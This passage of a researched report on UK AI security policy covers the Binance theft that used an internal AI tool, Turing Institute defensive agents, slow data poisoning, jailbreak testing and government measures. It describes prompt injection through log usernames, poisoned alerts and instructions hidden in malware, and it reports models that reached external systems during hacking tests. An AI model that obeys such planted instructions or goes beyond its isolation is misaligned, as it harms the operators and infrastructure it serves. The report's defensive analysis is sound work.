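Security companies' counts have the same problem. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* sorts 6,086 AI-related software flaws into overlapping categories whose totals add up to 8,204. Adversa AI, which sells AI security services, found that 70.6% of known incidents involved generative AI, but an incident can involve a chatbot without anyone attacking the model. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks. *Position* (2024), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, lists protecting intellectual property in models and data as one obstacle to reporting.

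The 18% figure is therefore not a sound basis for planning. Sima's broader point has better support. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigates break-ins, and it concluded in *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) that the most pressing problems were usually more basic, and rarely new, AI-specific attacks such as model theft. But even a correct count of past attacks would be little help in estimating how much damage the rare ones could do to a power network.

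The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is a useful test, because the attackers used one of the company's own AI tools. The attack began in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, an ordinary installation tool. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, therefore goes too far in blaming the use of AI to write software. Binance replaced the engineer's computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold customers' money.

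In September the attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used this engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems, according to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). On one of those systems they found a digital key that let them install software on Binance's servers, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Nine days later they emptied the first five wallets of one currency in four minutes.

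Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He said every other step was conventional and "none of it required a model". On the whole the case supports the sceptics, because nobody needed to poison Binance's training data or steal a model, and tighter control of that key might have prevented the theft.

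But a company that thought only about conventional break-ins could easily have left the AI tool off its list of things to protect. If the tool carried out requests from whoever was logged in, the fault lay in what Binance allowed it to do. If the attackers had to word their requests cleverly to get round its restrictions, the case is closer to an evasion attack. Either way, the tool was part of the attack surface. Binance rebuilt its AI tools and the wallet system afterwards.

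The case also shows how patient a well-resourced attacker can be. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money, and the exchange that lost it promised to cover its customers' losses. A power company can't undo a blackout by recovering money or compensating customers.

### AI agents as defenders

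The Turing is developing AI agents to defend infrastructure, and these could need similarly broad access. Greenberg writes in *Turing Institute Develops AI Cyber Tools to Defend Critical National Infrastructure* that the institute's researchers want to "shift the balance of power towards defenders", though the article does not quote Watson. One of their tools, Smoke and Mirrors, uses AI to imitate an industrial control system, so that malware reveals what it would do in a real one. They are also developing standard tests to compare AI agents on attack and defence.

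The job that the Alan Turing Institute advertised in August 2026 goes further. The recruit would build cyber-defence agents, based on language models, that protect old industrial equipment against known weaknesses without human direction. There is a good case for such agents where operators can't install the usual patches, but an agent that can change a control system's settings would also be a valuable target for attackers.

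An attacker might be able to manipulate a defensive agent without breaking into it, because the agent reads logs and alerts whose contents an intruder can often influence. For instance, the intruder could try to log in with a username that is really an instruction to the agent. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists laboratory attacks from August 2026 in which poisoned logs and alerts misled agents that investigate and repair incidents. The agents ran commands, exposed credentials and passed harmful fixes on to other agents. PointGuard sells AI security products, and laboratory results don't show how often this would work at a power station. Smoke and Mirrors, which can produce reports on how malware works, may face a similar problem. If a language model writes those reports, the malware's author could hide instructions for the model in the code.

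Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached external computer systems during hacking tests. IBM's experts attributed this to the models pursuing their assigned goals too aggressively in unusual test conditions, and warned of the risks if isolation fails.

A sensible precaution would be to let an agent propose changes but not make them. Engineers could test each change on a digital twin of the site and approve it before it reached the real equipment. This would slow the response to an attack, and the engineers would need to understand each change well enough to reject a bad one. The Turing's plans include digital twins and contests between attacking and defending teams. The advertisement also includes requirements for clear threat models and a written record of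 known failures, but does not mention attacks on the agents. The contests would be a good place to test such attacks, if the attacking team is allowed to target the defending agent as well as the equipment it protects.

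## How does this work fit into UK efforts on AI security and safety?

The programme Watson led at the Turing is one of several overlapping, publicly funded efforts on AI security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, writes guidance and suggests research questions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) brings together universities, companies and government agencies, and the Turing is a partner. None of the four is a regulator.

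### Guidance for developers

In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for developing AI securely. They cover everything from a system's design to its daily operation, and their main principle is that developers should take responsibility for their customers' security. Developers should also log a system's inputs, so that someone can investigate an attack, and measure its outputs well enough to notice sudden and gradual changes. The Alan Turing Institute quoted this advice in its 2024 call for research when it asked for better ways to monitor models.

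Gradual changes are harder to catch. Suppose a company sets an alarm for any week in which a model's error rate rises by a full percentage point. An attacker who feeds it bad data slowly enough to add 0.1 points a week will never trigger the alarm, but after a year the error rate will be 5.2 points higher. To catch this, the company also has to compare the model with its original version.

The government's January 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI has 13 principles. Under the code, for example, developers who take training data from the public internet should record where it came from and when they collected it, because they may not discover poisoning until after training. They can then use those records to work out which models were trained on the poisoned pages. Developers should also publish digital fingerprints of the model files they share, test systems before release,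 and dispose of old data and models safely.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had earlier paid for a study of the risks, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), in which the consultancy Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University mapped weaknesses at each stage of an AI system's life. They separated ordinary software flaws from those specific to AI, a distinction that was not defined in the 18% estimate of AI-specific attacks.

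Both the guidelines and the code are voluntary. The code uses "shall" for some steps and "should" for others, but a company must take the "shall" steps only if it wants to say it follows the code. A customer can also require the steps in a contract, as the water company could when it buys its pump monitor.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Pat McFadden, then a senior cabinet minister, announced LASR at a NATO conference on cyber defence in November 2024. The government initially put in £8.22 million and hoped industry would add more, according to Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research*. That would fund about 41 projects at the top rate in the Turing's 2024 call. The launch partners were the Foreign Office, DSIT, GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI, the Turing, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory (Dstl) and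 Plexal, an innovation company in London.

Oxford's contribution includes ten doctoral students across five departments and research on AI supply chains, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. Belfast works with companies on security technology, and Plexal recruits firms of all sizes. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes the Turing's role as doing research for the laboratory's national security aims and running research programmes with universities in Britain and allied countries. The 2024 call was broadly similar work, and was part of a multi-year programme with government agencies. Applications closed on 2 September 2024, nearly three months before LASR's launch.

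LASR's purpose is wider than AI security because it covers risks from AI as well as risks to it, according to Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security*.

LASR's visible work so far has mostly been helping small companies. In December 2024 it invited them to apply for its first programme, which let them test their security products on realistic problems (LASR, 2024). In 2025 it ran another on the security of AI agents, with support from the technology company Cisco. A third deals with supply chains. According to Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*, its aims include securing and monitoring AI on devices in critical infrastructure, which is the problem the pump monitor poses.

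LASR's research findings are harder to find. In May 2026 its home page still had placeholder Latin text where it should have advertised doctoral places at the Turing, Oxford and Belfast, though that may only mean that nobody was maintaining the website. Partners may also publish LASR research under their own names, and some of it may be secret. Even the Turing's 2024 call required researchers to get the programme's approval before publishing, though the institute promised not to withhold it unreasonably. The 250-document poisoning study involved two LASR partners, but AISI describes it as work with Anthropic and the Turing, so it is hard to justify counting it as a LASR result.

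### Protecting models and testing them

Part 6 of the 2024 call covers threats to AI systems together with threats from them, which are hard to separate in the most advanced models. A model that can write working malware is dangerous mainly if people can get it to do so. Developers therefore add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers with a second model, or banning users who misuse it. Wording a request to get past these safeguards is an evasion attack, usually called a jailbreak. Testing the safeguards is thus a form of security testing, but how much a failure matters depends on what the model can do.

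The institute asked how to set a "red line", a level of ability that would signal a much higher risk, and a "yellow line" below it that leaves time to act. Suppose a test consists of 100 hacking tasks and the red line is at 60. The developer needs two months to strengthen its safeguards, and new models solve five more tasks each month. Testers may also miss up to ten tasks that a model could solve with better instructions. The yellow line should then be at:

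$$60 - (2 \times 5) - 10 = 40$$

A lower line would give more warning, but it would also hold up more harmless models.

Another problem is how much an unsuccessful attack proves. Red teams are testers who play the part of attackers, and they have limited time. Suppose a certain kind of jailbreak works once in 200 tries on average, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that a red team makes 300 tries without a single success is:

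$$0.995^{300} \approx 0.22$$

So the team would miss the weakness 22% of the time. An attacker who makes 1,000 tries would have more than a 99% chance of getting through at least once. The institute wanted arguments for a model's safety that don't depend on a red team's failure to break it. It also suggested giving testers more information or access than real attackers would have, which would make the testers' failure more convincing.

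Attackers can also automate their attempts. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that produces jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks are "universal", meaning they work on many different requests. A few weeks of failed attempts by human testers would be poor evidence that a model could resist such an attack.

Some of the questions in part 6 are also relevant to theft. The institute asked how easily someone could get round identity checks and open a new account after a ban. A developer needs the answer to keep out both people who want help with malware and copiers like those Anthropic accused of using fraudulent accounts.

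### From AI safety to AI security

A poisoned model is a problem for both safety and security, as is the blackout caused by a faked temperature. But even perfect protection from attackers wouldn't make a model behave well. Rescorla points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that AI systems can misbehave badly when nobody is attacking them.

Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that the models that reached outside systems during hacking tests in the summer of 2026 mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. This was a security breach for the owners of those systems and a safety failure for the models' developers, and securing the models' weights would not have prevented it.

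On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change, though the government also said the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech.

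Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, responded the same month. She took AISI's new partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI (the most advanced models) for defence. She welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating the risks, which include cyber vulnerabilities in the models and the extraction of sensitive training data by an enemy. But she feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear systems for use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

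AISI doesn't seem to have dropped safety. Its 2025 research agenda included alignment (getting models to act as people intend) and keeping AI under human control, alongside research on cyber attacks. In November 2025 it published alignment tests of three Anthropic models. Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger, because AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A company that dislikes the results can presumably stop cooperating. But cooperation let AISI test a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release, and the poisoning study with Anthropic publicised a weakness in the kind of product Anthropic sells.

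### The Turing's turn to defence

In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, proposing that the institute shift its focus to defence, national security and "sovereign capability", roughly the ability to manage without relying on other countries. Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. Times Higher Education reported that in August Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to do more defence work, but said research on health and the environment would continue where it served the aims of the government or private funders. Innes announced her resignation three weeks later.

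One employee, who had consulted colleagues, thought that a single focus was "too narrow" for a technology with so many uses. Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) also quoted Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI. He didn't object to some defence work, but called an almost exclusive focus on it "a perversion of what the original mission of the Turing was". He wanted the institute to advise the government on ethical regulation, and he worried that the change was a cover for management failures. DSIT replied that the Turing relied heavily on public money, so it was fair for the government to have some say in its future. That is a good reason for ministers to have influence, but it doesn't show that defence is the best use of the institute.

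The management was in trouble. Whistleblowers had complained to the Charity Commission about misuse of public funds, and three directors and the chief technology officer left within months. Horton (2025) reports in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* that Gurr said independent investigators had found "no substance" in the allegations.

The programme the institute launched in October 2025 was a compromise. It kept health and the environment alongside defence, but the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that didn't fit. In the House of Lords, someone asked how the government would stop the new cyber-defence work from affecting funding for other AI research. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, listed the three areas and welcomed the chair's commitment to defence, but gave no guarantee about funding (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

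The October programme includes research on AI security, but the main new defence mission uses AI for the cyber defence of infrastructure, so more defence work doesn't necessarily mean more AI security.

The funding body UK Research and Innovation pushed the institute further in the same direction in April 2026. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recognised "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged value for money and strategic alignment "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, whereas the October programme had three areas. They also wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny, which critics of the management could welcome whatever they thought of the mission.

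The new chief executive, George Williamson, came from HMGCC, the government's centre for national security engineering. He told The Guardian in October 2026 that national resilience would be the institute's main focus (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). The US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models in June, and Williamson argued that Britain shouldn't depend solely on systems it can't inspect or control, or that others could switch off. Adversarial training and encryption don't protect against a supplier turning the model off. The difficulty of inspecting models, however, is a familiar problem in AI security, because a buyer who can't look inside a model has to take its provenance largely on trust.

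Williamson accepted that the Turing couldn't match the budgets of the big AI companies and suggested that it build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. Britain could inspect these and keep them running, but ownership wouldn't protect them from poisoned training data. He also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities some in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity.

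On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a follow-up review had found "positive progress" on value for money. Watson appears to have stayed out of the public argument about the institute's direction.

### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October the government announced a set of measures on AI risks in Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Few of them deal mainly with attacks on AI:

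| Measure | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to strengthen the government's cyber defences | Attacks on ordinary systems, including attacks using AI |
| Consider stronger protection for essential services in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Emerging AI risks, including AI that evades human oversight |
| Prepare for major incidents involving AI agents | Misuse and failures, but an attacker could also hijack an agent |
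| Look at how organisations could report near misses | Any cause, including attacks on AI |
| Have AISI evaluate the newest models | Dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them |
| Support AI verification, which checks claims about how developers built and tested a system | Trust in AI, including the provenance questions that the Turing raised |

The defensive work was furthest along. Two pilots had already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The rest was mostly planning. The government still had to work out the legal changes with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services, and it promised details on verification in the coming months. AI minister Kanishka Narayan urged companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control, but this was not yet a legal duty. He said he wanted Britain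 to be among the hardest countries "to attack using artificial intelligence", which is a different aim from making its AI hard to attack.

The NCSC has a similar emphasis. In October it added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a collection of questions it wants researchers to work on. It introduced the chapter by describing how frontier AI is changing what attackers and defenders can do, so its starting point is the use of AI rather than attacks on it. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient. It followed this in December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

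Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attacks using AI would probably grow because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. But Martin noted that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches.

In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute's priorities were almost the reverse. It concentrated on the security of AI models themselves and said that technical research on cyber threats from AI would not be its main focus for the first year, because much of that work was speculative and could be sensitive. The emphasis has since changed, which is understandable given how much better AI has become at hacking. But a government department that installs a frontier model to look for flaws in its network also has to log the model's inputs and check whether someone has tampered with it, as the NCSC advised in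 2023.
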